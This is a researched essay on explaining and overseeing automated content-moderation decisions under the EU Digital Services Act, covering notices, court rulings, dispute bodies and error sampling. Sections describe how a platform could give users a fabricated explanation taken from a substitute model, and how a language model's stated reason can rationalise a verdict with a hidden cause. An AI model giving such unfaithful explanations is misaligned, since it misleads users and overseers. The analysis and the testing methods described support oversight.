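The item on automation covers both detection and decision because software may do one without the other. It may detect a post that a person then removes, or remove a post that a person reported. A user who knows that nobody has watched her video has a good reason to ask for a person to review it. Article 17 does not require the platform to disclose the classifier's score, the threshold or the software's error rate.

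### Two notices for one removal

Suppose that the platform has set its upper threshold at 0.85, so its software removes the clip of the air strike for graphic violence at a score of 0.88. A poor notice might read:

> We removed your video because it goes against our Community Guidelines. We use technology and human review to keep our community safe. If you think we made a mistake, visit our Help Centre.

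An adequate notice for the same removal might read:

> On 4 May at 14:12 we permanently removed your 42-second video from our service in all countries. Our software found the video and removed it automatically. Nobody had reported it, and no staff member watched it. The software detected dead bodies between seconds 11 and 19. Section 4.2 of our terms prohibits close-up footage of dead bodies unless the person posting it is documenting or condemning violence. The software analysed the footage but not your caption, and found no sign that this exception applied. You can complain to us free of charge within six months. You can also go to a certified dispute body or to court. Links to all three are below.

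The two notices leave the user with different arguments:

| Argument on appeal | With the poor notice | With the adequate notice |
|---|---|---|
| The exception for documentation applies, because the caption asks viewers to save the footage as evidence | Only if she guesses the rule | Yes |
| Seconds 11 to 19 show rubble and clothing, not bodies | No | Yes |
| The software ignored the caption | No | Yes |
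| No person has looked at the video yet | No, since "technology and human review" fits either case | Yes |
| A warning screen would have been enough | Yes, but only in general terms | Yes, for those eight seconds |

With the poor notice, she would probably think the flag on the wall caused the removal and write in her appeal that she does not support the armed group. That would be true but irrelevant to a removal for graphic violence, and a reviewer with only seconds to decide might well reject the appeal.

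Article 17 clearly requires most of the adequate notice. The sentence about the caption is less certain, because a platform could argue that the "facts and circumstances relied on" do not include what its software ignored. But the notice must also enable the user to appeal effectively, and the caption is her best evidence. The platform would not need staff to write such notices, because its log already contains the time, the rule and how the removal came about, and a classifier that scores individual frames can identify the relevant seconds of video.

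### The rule, the features and the counterfactual

People use "explanation" to mean three different things. A rule explanation shows how the policy applies to the post. For example, section 4.2 prohibits close-ups of bodies, and the clip contains some. A feature explanation identifies what in the clip raised the score, which might be the bodies, the smoke or the shaking camera. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome. If the user had blurred seconds 11 to 19, for example, the score might have dropped to 0.52 and the clip would have stayed up.

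These explanations can differ. The classifier may have reached 0.88 mainly because of smoke, which was common in the violent training clips. The rule explanation would still be correct, because the clip does show bodies. Uploading the clip at a lower resolution might bring its score below the 0.85 threshold, although it would still break the rule. The original score would also fall below the threshold if it were raised to 0.90, which only the platform can do.

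The user mainly needs to know which rule was applied and the facts behind the decision, since her appeal is about whether the clip broke the rule. A counterfactual helps her if she wants to post an acceptable version. The platform can reasonably limit it to changes that matter under the policy, such as blurring the bodies, because advice about changing the clip's resolution would mostly help people evade the software.

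An appeal reviewer needs the rule with its exceptions and a note of anything the software did not examine. A feature explanation can direct her to the right eight seconds of the clip, but she has to judge the clip itself, not the score. The experiments with Snapchat's moderators suggest that even good explanations of a flag may not help her notice that the flag is wrong.

The engineer needs features and counterfactuals for many posts at once. If smoke contributed heavily to one wrong removal, that could be a fluke, but if it contributed heavily to 300 of 1,000 wrong removals, she knows which harmless examples to add to the training data. The rule explanation is of little use to her because it doesn't describe how the software reached its score.

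### What courts have ordered companies to explain

Article 17 requires a rule explanation. A user in the EU who wants more can turn to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading ruling on that phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain sociodemographic data equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

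An expert advising the Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to each of her data, and a year of scores calculated under the same rule, so that she could check the result. The EU court held only that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement, and a company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

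Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrets. The court ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. Austria therefore could not apply a rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a business secret.

This right applies only when software alone makes a moderation decision, on the basis of personal data, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Removing one video may not qualify, but restricting a whole account is more likely to. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that a court in Ghent found Meta in breach of the GDPR over a shadow ban, which hides a user's posts from others without telling the user. Meta had not disclosed that it used automated decision-making, what logic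 the system followed or what consequences to expect.

The fullest record of such a dispute comes from Amsterdam. In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a legal academic there, posted on X about criticism of an EU proposal to combat child sexual abuse by scanning private chats. X's software for detecting child exploitation material flagged the post, and X restricted his account. His posts vanished from search results and the timelines of people who did not follow him. Mekić found out from other users. When he complained, he received a standard reply pointing him to the Help Centre. In January 2024, after he had sued, X's representative finally identified the post and conceded that it had broken no rule.

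On 5 July, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) held that hiding an account restricts the visibility of its posts, so X owed Mekić a statement of reasons. X pointed to three messages, one of which it could not prove he had received, but none met the requirements of Article 17 of the DSA. The court also rejected the argument that X was too large to send such notices, because the DSA imposes more obligations on large platforms.

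The court found that X had breached Article 17 but refused to issue a formal declaration, because by then Mekić knew the reason and had claimed no harm. It ordered X to provide a proper contact point and to pay him $1.87, part of his subscription fee. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) calls this payment the first award of damages under the DSA, but the court based it on breach of contract. By this logic, a platform can withhold its reasons until a user sues and still avoid a formal declaration by giving them in court.

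His separate GDPR case produced much more information. A day earlier, the Amsterdam District Court had ordered X to explain the factors behind the automated restriction. According to Pinsent Masons, X also had to provide information about his "reputation scores", the labels on his account and the entries about him in Guano, X's internal log of moderation actions, or pay €4,000 for each day of delay. X released the log with large parts blacked out and appealed.

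ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) recounts how the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, in its ruling of 14 April 2026, read the unredacted log and examined X's reasons for secrecy section by section. X could not show how revealing the labels to this one user would help anybody get around its systems. The court let X withhold only the names of employees and the exact times of automated actions, since bot operators could learn from the times how fast X's systems respond. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), said the ruling applied existing law and did not interpret it in a new way. Even so, a legal academic needed two and a half years to obtain a nearly complete log about one restriction, which makes the right a poor substitute for an adequate notice at the start.

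### Whether reasons change what users think and do

Reasons may also persuade people that a removal was fair and teach them the rules. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had a post removed. About 37 percent did not understand why, and only 18 percent agreed that the removal was appropriate. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to expect to post again. The explanation may not have caused this difference, because communities that explain their removals may also have clearer rules or friendlier moderators.

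Later work on Reddit supports this. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) cites research in which explanations made further rule-breaking less likely, and *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites a finding that it made no significant difference whether a person or a bot provided them. Explanations may also benefit onlookers. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), users who saw the explanation for someone else's removal later posted more than comparable users who had not.

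Part of the improvement probably comes from the removal itself. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) studied a Reddit debating community and used the delay between a rule-breaking comment and its removal to separate the removal's effect from the surrounding circumstances. Removal reduced later violations but did not otherwise improve behaviour.

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, complicates the advice to explain as much as possible. It analysed 11.8 million explained removals on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, and counted users as compliant if they neither cut back sharply on posting nor went on to have an unusually high share of posts removed. On a scale from 0 to 100, average compliance was 4.5 points higher after notices from bots than after notices from individual moderators, and 7.8 points higher than after notices from a shared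 team account. This does not necessarily mean that users prefer bots, because about 55 percent of the bots' notices concerned account problems, such as a new account or too few reputation points, compared with 15 percent of individual moderators' notices. The gap persisted within each type of violation, but bots may still have handled the simpler cases.

Longer removal messages were associated with more repeat violations, especially after harmful or illegal posts. Messages with more logical reasoning were associated with fewer repeat violations when the problem was formatting, which a user can easily correct, but with more when the problem was the user's account. Moderators may write longer messages to people who were already hostile, so the length itself may be harmless. Because the study included only removals with explanations, it cannot show whether a long explanation is worse than none.

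The same notice may also be more useful to some readers than to others. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write feedback on remarks that were insensitive towards minorities in Bangladesh, with and without access to explanations from members of those minorities. Fifteen people judged the feedback, and how useful they found it varied with their ethnicity but not their religion. The group was too small to establish the size of the difference, but the result is a reason to test notices on people outside the majority population too.

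User satisfaction is a misleading measure of how well a notice supports oversight. A notice that convinced everyone that every removal was fair would also discourage complaints about the wrong ones, and appeal teams find errors through those complaints. A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would send different notices for removals that experts had already judged right or wrong and measure whether users became more likely to contest the wrong ones.

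### Why a user cannot verify a reason alone

Even a precise notice may be untrue. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the user to someone a bouncer turns away from a club. A bouncer who rejects people for their skin colour will not admit it. He will blame their shoes, and a person who is wearing trainers cannot prove that the shoes were not the reason.

The researchers proved that a dishonest online service can always do the same. Suppose the platform's software removes violent clips more readily when the soundtrack is in Arabic, and the platform wants to hide this. It can proceed as follows:

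1. It makes the decision *y* = *C*(*x*), where *C* is the real system and *x* includes the language of the soundtrack.
2. It finds a second, respectable system *C*′ that ignores the language but gives the same answer for this clip, so that *C*′(*x*) = *y*.
3. It sends the user the decision *y* with an explanation of *C*′.

A suitable *C*′ always exists, because it has to agree with the real system about only one clip. The user can confirm that the explanation fits her video and the decision, but she cannot check whether the platform applies the same rule to everyone else. The woman in the Dun & Bradstreet case had grounds for suspicion only because a very good score did not fit a refusal. A fabricated bad score would have fit, and she would have had no reason to doubt it.

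False explanations create contradictions across cases. If a platform removes footage under its rule about bodies but leaves up the same footage with a German soundtrack, the rule cannot explain both decisions. But Le Merrer and Trédan found that an observer who collects several explanations is unlikely to find such a contradiction in practice, and an ordinary user sees only the notices about her own posts. Their proof shows what a dishonest company could do, but it is not evidence that platforms lie. An honest company can also send a false reason, for example if a template inserts the wrong rule.

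Several checks can reduce this problem, but all of them need someone other than the individual user. A group of testers can upload pairs of clips that differ only in the soundtrack. Users can pool their notices along with the posts they concern, since the Commission's public database leaves out the posts. A regulator or court can compare the notice with the platform's internal log, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did. That comparison is most reliable if the system recorded the component, model version, score and threshold at the moment of removal, before anyone complained. Le Merrer and Trédan also call for research into cryptographic methods that could let a company prove its explanation is genuine.

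### When a language model writes the reason

A language model that applies the policy to a post can also write the notice. The notice may read like an excellent rule explanation without describing what produced the verdict, even if nobody intends to deceive. The model generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text before it, so if it gives its verdict first, the reason that follows is written to fit the verdict and cannot have caused it. Asking for the reason first only partly helps, because the Arabic soundtrack might push the model towards removal and towards writing about bodies without being mentioned. A reason's fluency is no evidence of whether it describes what produced the verdict, since GPT-3 could argue on request either that a tweet was hateful or that the same tweet was harmless.

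If the clip really does break the rule, an appeal reviewer deciding this one case mostly does not need to know what caused the verdict, because she can judge the stated reason against the video. But the cause matters for equal treatment. If the soundtrack is the real trigger, Arabic speakers lose clips that other users keep, even though each removal can look correct on its own. The cause also matters to the engineer, who would otherwise try to correct how the model recognises bodies when the fault lies elsewhere.

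A platform can test whether the stated reason for a removal influenced the model by changing what the reason refers to and running the model again. Suppose a model removed 200 clips, and the stated reason each time was visible bodies. Blurring the bodies changes the verdict for 140 clips, while blurring an equally large area elsewhere in the picture changes it for 20, so the bodies influenced most of the verdicts. If blurring the bodies had changed only 25, the stated reason would have had little influence. The platform should also change things that the stated reason leaves out. If replacing the Arabic soundtrack with a German one reverses 30 removals, the notices omitted a cause.

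The test has limits. A clip that breaks two rules may stay down when the team edits out either violation, even though both were genuine reasons for the removal. Blurring can also make a clip look unlike anything in the model's training data. Some models produce different results for the same input, so the team has to run each version several times to separate the effect of the edit from random variation.

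A platform can make notices easier to check by having the model fill in fixed fields instead of writing free prose. The fields could cover the rule, the relevant seconds of video, the exceptions considered and the material examined. A reviewer can check the first three against the clip and the policy. The platform's software can fill in the last from its record of the model's input, so the notice cannot list a caption that the model never received.

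## Giving outside appeal bodies what they need to decide a case

A user who disagrees with a platform's reason for a moderation decision can appeal first to the platform and then to an outside body. The platform's appeal team can open the disputed post in its system, but an outside body usually has to ask the platform for it.

### From internal complaint to dispute body

Article 20 of the DSA gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain. The platform must reverse a decision that the complaint shows to be wrong. Qualified staff must supervise the process, though lawyers disagree about how closely.

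Under Article 21, the user can also go to an out-of-court dispute body certified by a national regulator, without first complaining to the platform. The body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must engage with it in good faith but does not have to follow its ruling. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven such bodies, all free to users. The platform pays the body's fee whichever side wins.

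Most disputes never reach an outside body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems since the DSA took effect, and platforms reversed almost 50 million, or 30 percent. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed. Platforms received an average of about 41 million internal complaints every six months, more than 20,000 for each of those outside disputes.

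Users who could not inspect the moderation software still obtained almost 50 million reversals by complaining, which is strong evidence that oversight without inspection has some value. But the total does not separate reversals by people from reversals by a second automated system. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) records a January 2026 question to the Commission about how it enforces the ban on deciding complaints by automated means alone. If a language model reversed many of the classifiers' decisions, human oversight deserves less of the credit. The total also does not show whether platforms fixed the causes of the errors. For example, a single faulty threshold could have caused a million of the reversals and still be in use.

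A complaint also depends on what the form lets users submit. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). According to the Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users contesting the removal or demotion of a post will get a text box for their arguments and can attach up to three files. The woman who posted the clip of the air strike could then point to her caption and attach the original recording. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, objects that the problem of unjustified account suspensions remains unsolved. HateAid (2025), a German group that supports victims of online abuse, found further obstacles on various platforms, including missing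 reference numbers, incomplete feedback and, in some cases, no internal complaint procedure.

### Seven in ten decisions without the post

The main evidence about outside review comes from Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin. It started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board and is now funded by the fees that platforms pay for each case, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. The Centre therefore has a financial interest when it criticises platforms for telling too few users about it, because more cases bring it more fees.

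When the Centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the post. For a suspended account, it asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Its staff then judge whether the platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. If the post has not arrived after 30 days, the Centre can usually open it through the user's link, provided the platform left it up. If the platform removed it, the link is useless, and the Centre may make a default decision, which is a ruling for the user because the platform did not supply the disputed content.

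Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* records 10,285 decisions. The Centre saw the content in 2,907 of them, overturning the platform 1,714 times and upholding it 1,193 times. The other 7,378, or 72 percent, were default decisions. The types of dispute differed widely (the number of default decisions on suspensions follows from the other totals):

| What the user contested | Decided on the content | Platform overturned | Default decisions |
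|---|---|---|---|
| A post the platform left up | more than 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| A post the platform removed | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| A suspended account | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |
| All decisions | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

The Centre saw the content in about two thirds of its decisions on posts left up, one third of those on removed posts and under 3 percent of those on suspensions. Much of this difference is probably due to its ability to open public links. An outside body can therefore check fairly well whether a platform was right to leave a post up, but it depends on the platform to check a removal or a ban, the decisions that restrict the user's own speech. There is little evidence on footage like the clip of the air strike. The Centre decided only 14 removals for violent and graphic content after seeing the post, overturning six, and 36 removals under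 rules on dangerous organisations, overturning 22.

In these cases the Centre had asked only for a photo, a video or a comment, so the complexity of machine learning was not the obstacle.

### Why platforms do not send the post

Some platforms told Appeals Centre Europe that they could not find the content, even though the user had supplied the details the platforms had agreed were enough to identify it. Others sent the text of the user's profile instead, which was of little use. Platforms sometimes argued that Article 21 did not cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing content that might break the rules. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes.

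Some platforms can plausibly claim that they cannot find a post. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues write that separate internal systems can make it hard to follow a decision from start to finish and assemble an account's history. But if a platform cannot find the post that led to a ban, its own appeal team presumably can't see it either, which casts doubt on the internal review of that ban.

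Reference numbers solve part of the problem. Meta lets users generate a number that, in many cases, automatically identifies the post and the action taken against it. Users who wanted Meta to remove someone else's post, however, could get a number only after Meta had rejected both their report and their appeal. TikTok provided no such number, so its staff had to search by hand. In Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025*, a decision took 118 days on average for TikTok, 57 for Facebook and 37 for Instagram, though the Centre's early delays did not affect Instagram disputes, which it began accepting only in May 2025.

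Platforms also give legal reasons for withholding content. CCIA, a technology trade association, argued in its *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that the duty of good faith did not make clear what information platforms had to provide. Platforms also need a legal basis under the GDPR for sharing personal data and must share no more than necessary. In December 2025, a partnership that includes Google, Meta and TikTok complained that the rules on sharing information were unpredictable, according to MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025). The privacy concern is reasonable, since a removed post may show a victim's face, a home address or an intimate picture of someone who has no part in the dispute. Sending such posts securely and deleting them after the decision would be a better response than sending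 nothing.

A formal agreement may change little, as YouTube's record shows. By the end of August 2025, YouTube had sent the Centre no content, and the Centre had decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, 13 by default and 16 by opening the user's link. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* quotes a YouTube spokesperson's reply that the Centre "has not put in place the privacy safeguards necessary" to share user data. The two sides then signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first posts. But according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), the Centre requested more than 850 pieces of content from Google, YouTube's owner, between October 2025 and September 2026 and received two. YouTube also maintains that the DSA does not cover comments, which may account for some of the missing material.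 The same report notes that Meta has become somewhat better at sharing content for suspensions.

### What a default decision is worth

Suppose the woman takes the removal of her clip to the Centre, and the platform does not send the video. After 30 days, she wins by default. The decision contains no finding about the bodies, the caption or the exception for documentation, because nobody at the Centre has seen the clip. The platform can still leave the clip offline. If she goes to court, the decision gives the judge no independent assessment of the video. Users frustrated by this outcome write to the Centre every week.

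Platforms also have an argument against following default decisions. In the few suspension disputes that the Centre decided by reviewing the content, it upheld the platform about two thirds of the time. At that rate, more than 3,000 of the roughly 5,000 default decisions would have favoured people whose accounts the platform had rightly suspended. The real share could be quite different, because the cases in which platforms sent content are not a random sample, and platforms may find it easier to produce a post when the violation is obvious. But a platform that restored every account after a default decision would almost certainly restore some that belonged to scammers or harassers. Only a review of the content can distinguish them from wrongly banned users, and the platform controls whether that review takes place.

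A decision on the content may not help the user either, because the platform may not carry it out. After reviewing more than 1,000 posts reported by three civil-society organisations, the Centre knew of only a handful of decisions that platforms had carried out. In one case, it ruled that a TikTok video with a fake voiceover of a newsreader broke the platform's policy on AI-generated content, but the video was still online in mid-April 2026. In another dispute, Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture, in which he had blurred the nipples as its rules require, about three months after he submitted the dispute. In the Centre's first report, Meta had carried out about half of the rulings against it to which it replied, some 100 cases. The share may well have been lower among the rulings to which it did not reply.

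### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

It would be a mistake to conclude from the 59 percent that platforms get most of their decisions wrong. People choose which decisions to contest, and they are more likely to contest the wrong ones. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly, and a dispute body decides every case correctly:

| | Wrong removals | Correct removals |
|---|---|---|
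| All removals | 500 | 9,500 |
| Removals that users contest | 100 | 95 |

The body overturns 100 of 195 decisions, or 51 percent, although only 5 percent of the removals were wrong. If better notices led half of the 95 users with weak cases not to complain, the overturn rate would rise to about 68 percent with no additional mistakes by the platform. Neither overturn rate counts the 400 wrong removals that nobody contested, so successful appeals give only a minimum count of errors.

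The Centre's figures depend heavily on who uses it. Nearly half of its decisions on content, 1,433 of 2,907, concerned posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up. More than a third came from the three civil-society organisations, which look for such posts and won 68 percent of their cases.

In the twelve months to September 2026, the Centre overturned 74 percent of the decisions it could review, up from 59 percent previously. Part of the increase may reflect a different mix of disputes. Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* reports that the Centre found violations in 86 percent of more than 1,000 cases where platforms had left up suspected fraud. The previous report contained only 45 such decisions. Adding 1,000 cases with an 86 percent overturn rate to the earlier 2,907 would raise the overall rate to 66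 percent, even if platforms' decisions had not got worse.

Fees also affect which cases reach appeal bodies. Sullivan and colleagues describe a laboratory game from 2018 and 2019 in which the economist Lenka Fiala and the legal scholar Martin Husovec tested outside dispute settlement. Platforms' decisions became more accurate when the body's ruling was binding and complainants paid a noticeable fee, refundable if they won. The DSA made rulings non-binding and a small user fee optional, and competition between the bodies then drove the fee to zero. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system now rewards quantity over quality. Their view comes from working with the partnership of platforms that pays for the disputes, but it is still worth testing. A refundable fee would probably discourage hopeless complaints, but it might also discourage people with good cases who have little money or don't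 expect to win.

Overturn rates are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for measuring how often platforms err. The Slovak civic association digiQ reported posts to platforms, mostly hate speech in Slovak, and the Centre disagreed with 84 percent of the decisions to leave them up. That rate is a good reason to test how well the platforms' software handles Slovak, though it does not measure how much Slovak hate speech they miss.

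### What the other bodies found

Eder and colleagues compare reports from five certified bodies, but they all have a stake in the system's growth because two of them work for one of the bodies, User Rights in Berlin, and the others work for a company that sells moderation software. User Rights received 8,749 cases and declared 4,281 inadmissible. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded proceedings, but in only 72.1 percent of those that received a substantive legal review.

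User Rights faced the same shortage of material as the Centre. Where it expected the platform to supply restricted content, it decided 66 percent of cases on the basis of missing information, almost always in the user's favour. Austria's dispute body, RTR, reported that a complicated registration process with platforms hindered cooperation in about 44 percent of admissible cases. The interface that its Hungarian counterpart had for exchanging cases with the platform it dealt with most had technical problems throughout 2025. CEAH, a smaller body, complained that brief, standardised answers weakened the factual basis for its decisions.

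User Rights reports that the final outcome matched its assessment in nearly 90 percent of cases at TikTok but only about 13 percent at Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted in 69 percent of cases at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and less than 7 percent at Meta. These companies are subject to the same law, so such a large difference suggests that cooperation depends mostly on the platform's own choices. The mix of disputes may also play a part, since suspensions are harder to settle.

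Some appeal bodies first send the user's explanation to the platform and invite it to reconsider. At User Rights, platforms corrected their decisions at this stage in 35.8 percent of completed cases, ranging from about 2 percent for one platform to more than half for another. At CEAH, they did so in 16 of 165. The user can get her post back quickly this way, and the platform does not have to send the post to anyone. But the body does not learn why the platform was wrong, and other users with the same problem still have to complain.

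The European Commission commissioned the *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* from outside experts and published it in November 2026. The study lists the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions among five problem areas. It recommends common practices and structured cooperation, but does not assess whether any platform has broken the law.

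### Finding the cause of a wrong decision

Dispute bodies rule on individual posts. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company created and finances through a trust, also tries to find out what went wrong. The Board takes few cases. Its ruling on a post binds Meta, and it can ask the company how it reached the original decision. It can also recommend changes to rules and systems. Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations but does not have to adopt them.

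The Board's breast cancer decision of January 2021 shows why restoring a post is not enough. In October 2020, a woman in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It combined eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. The platform's rules allowed uncovered nipples in posts raising awareness of breast cancer, but its software failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" in the image and so removed the post. After the Board selected the case, the company restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide.

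The Board continued anyway, and recommended that the company improve its detection of text in images and regularly check a representative sample of automated removals for mistakes. Meta later improved how Instagram recognises posts about breast cancer. As a result, in one month of early 2023, about 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed went to human reviewers instead. To bring this about, the Board needed to know only that the software had acted without human review and had missed the text.

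The removal in the Colombian police cartoon case, which the Board decided in September 2022, had a different cause. A Facebook user had posted a drawing that altered the crest of Colombia's national police to show officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it because it matched an image in one of the company's matching banks (databases of banned files). Somebody had wrongly added the cartoon to the bank, and the software removed copies posted by many users. Of these users, 215 appealed, and 98 percent won. Yet Meta did not take the cartoon out of the bank until the case reached the Board.

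Reviewers correctly restored about 210 copies of the cartoon, but these decisions did not stop the next removal. The weak form of the argument from opacity predicts this. The missing information was simple and nontechnical, and anyone who had counted the successful appeals for each entry in the bank would have noticed the cartoon. The Board recommended that Meta reassess entries with many successful appeals and publish the error rates of its banks.

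Human errors can be just as hard to see from outside. In *Platforms on the hook?*, Vargas Penagos (2025) recounts a Board case about a Pakistani politician who had called in parliament for officials, including himself, to be hanged. Meta's systems flagged a news outlet's video of the speech 45 times. One human reviewer found a violation, another found none, and specialists then decided to leave the video up. The Board agreed. Someone who saw only the final decision would not have known that the rule was unclear enough to divide trained reviewers.

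In its 2024 paper *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the Board drew on such cases to argue that automation can multiply one person's mistake across a platform, and that outsiders need more information to assess these systems. The dispute bodies have not adopted this method. As of 2026, Appeals Centre Europe decides individual disputes and leaves general observations about policy out of its decisions. It did send examples, including the Slovak posts from digiQ, to the European Commission and the national regulators for their report on systemic risks. The Centre wrote that these posts had either got past the platforms' filters or never been assessed. It could not tell which had happened, and the two failures would need different fixes.

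### The case file

The dispute bodies' own association lists the sharing of content among the steps that need guidance from regulators, in the ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector*. The post alone would let a body decide many more cases, but it would not show where an error came from. A complete file would contain the following items:

| Item | Error it can expose |
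|---|---|
| The post as users saw it, with its caption, sound, date and surrounding conversation | The decision ignored context, such as the caption asking viewers to save the footage as evidence |
| The rule and its exceptions, in the version in force at the time | The platform applied the wrong rule, overlooked an exception or used a later version |
| The notice sent to the user | The stated reason differs from the one in the platform's log |
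| The user's explanation and evidence | The platform lacked a fact that only the user knew, such as who had filmed the clip |
| A log of the automated steps, with the input, model version, score and threshold | The software never received the caption, or a faulty update or threshold caused the removal |
| For a match, the entry in the bank and the reason somebody added it | The entry was wrong, as with the Colombian cartoon |
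| Each human decision, with the time spent, the language skills of the reviewer and what the screen showed | A reviewer approved the machine's verdict within seconds, could not understand the caption or disagreed with a colleague |
| For a suspension, every violation counted against the account, with the posts | The ban rests on a violation that the platform had already withdrawn or should never have counted |
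| Decisions and appeal results for copies of the same post | The platform treated identical posts differently or kept repeating an error that appeals had exposed |
| The action taken after the ruling | The platform agreed to restore the post but never did, or its software removed the post again |

A body needs the first four items to judge a single removal, and the history of violations to judge a ban. The Centre asks for only the last violating post in suspension cases. If a platform bans an account after five violations, the body cannot tell from that post whether the earlier four violations were genuine. The log, the bank entry, the human decisions and the results for copies mainly help to find the cause. They would be most useful when a body sees several similar cases, and a platform could supply them then instead of attaching them to every dispute.

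Much of this file contains no personal data about third parties. The user often has her own copy of the post. She could send it to the dispute body, which would compute a hash that tolerates compression, and the platform could confirm that the hash matches the post it removed. The dispute body could then decide the case of the woman with the forty-second clip on its content, without the platform sending the video. This method would not help users who kept no copy.

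## Measuring how often automated decisions are wrong

An outside body can establish that a platform was wrong about one post, but measuring how often the software is wrong requires a random sample of decisions. An overseer needs to have the posts and be able to choose which ones to check, but does not need to understand the model. On most large platforms, only the company meets both conditions, although researchers have measured precision and recall from outside on Bluesky, where posts are public.

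### Estimating precision

To estimate precision, a platform draws removals at random and has experts judge each post again without seeing the machine's score. The sample size comes from the same formula as the number of seeded errors. If about 96 percent of removals are right, estimating that figure to within one percentage point takes 1.96² × 0.96 × 0.04 / 0.01², or about 1,475 posts. A margin of half a point takes four times as many. The total number of removals hardly matters, so about 1,475 posts are enough whether a platform removes 100,000 posts or 100 million.

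One person would need about six weeks to carefully re-review 1,475 posts at ten minutes each. The result would describe only the removals as a whole, and a separate figure for each of the EU's 24 official languages would require 24 such samples. That is 35,400 posts, or about three and a half years of one person's work. A language with only 2,000 removals in the period would still need a sample of about 850.

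The sample has to include posts that the platform has since restored, or it will leave out known errors. The margin-of-error formula is also unreliable when errors are very rare. If experts check 300 removals and find no mistakes, it gives a margin of error of zero, although the true error rate could still be 1 percent. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), all at Meta, warn in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that the usual intervals are too narrow when precision is near 99 percent. Platforms often report precision not far below that.

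### Why recall is harder

To estimate recall, reviewers have to find violations among the posts the software left up. Suppose users upload a million posts, 1,000 of which break the rules, and the software has a recall of 52 percent and a precision of 96 percent. It removes about 542 posts, 520 of them correctly. The other 480 violations remain among more than 999,000 posts. A random sample of 1,475 of the remaining posts would contain, on average, less than one violation. Reviewers would have to check about 208,000 posts to find 100 violations, and the true recall could still be anywhere from about 48 to 57 percent.

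A platform can save most of this labour by sampling more heavily among high-scoring posts and then weighting the results. If 400 of the 480 missed violations are among the 10,000 highest-scoring posts that stayed up, reviewers will find about 100 of them by checking 2,500 of those posts. The other 80 violations are scattered among some 989,000 low-scoring posts, and the score does not help reviewers find them. They may include new slogans, coded insults or posts in a language the model has hardly been trained on.

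Another method is to sample views instead of posts, so that reviewers spend their time on what people see. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) presents the "violative view rate" as an indication of how well YouTube's automated systems work. Reviewers judge a sample of views, excluding spam. Between 0.10 and 0.12 percent of views worldwide went to videos that broke the rules in the first quarter of 2025, and between 0.14 and 0.15 percent in the second.

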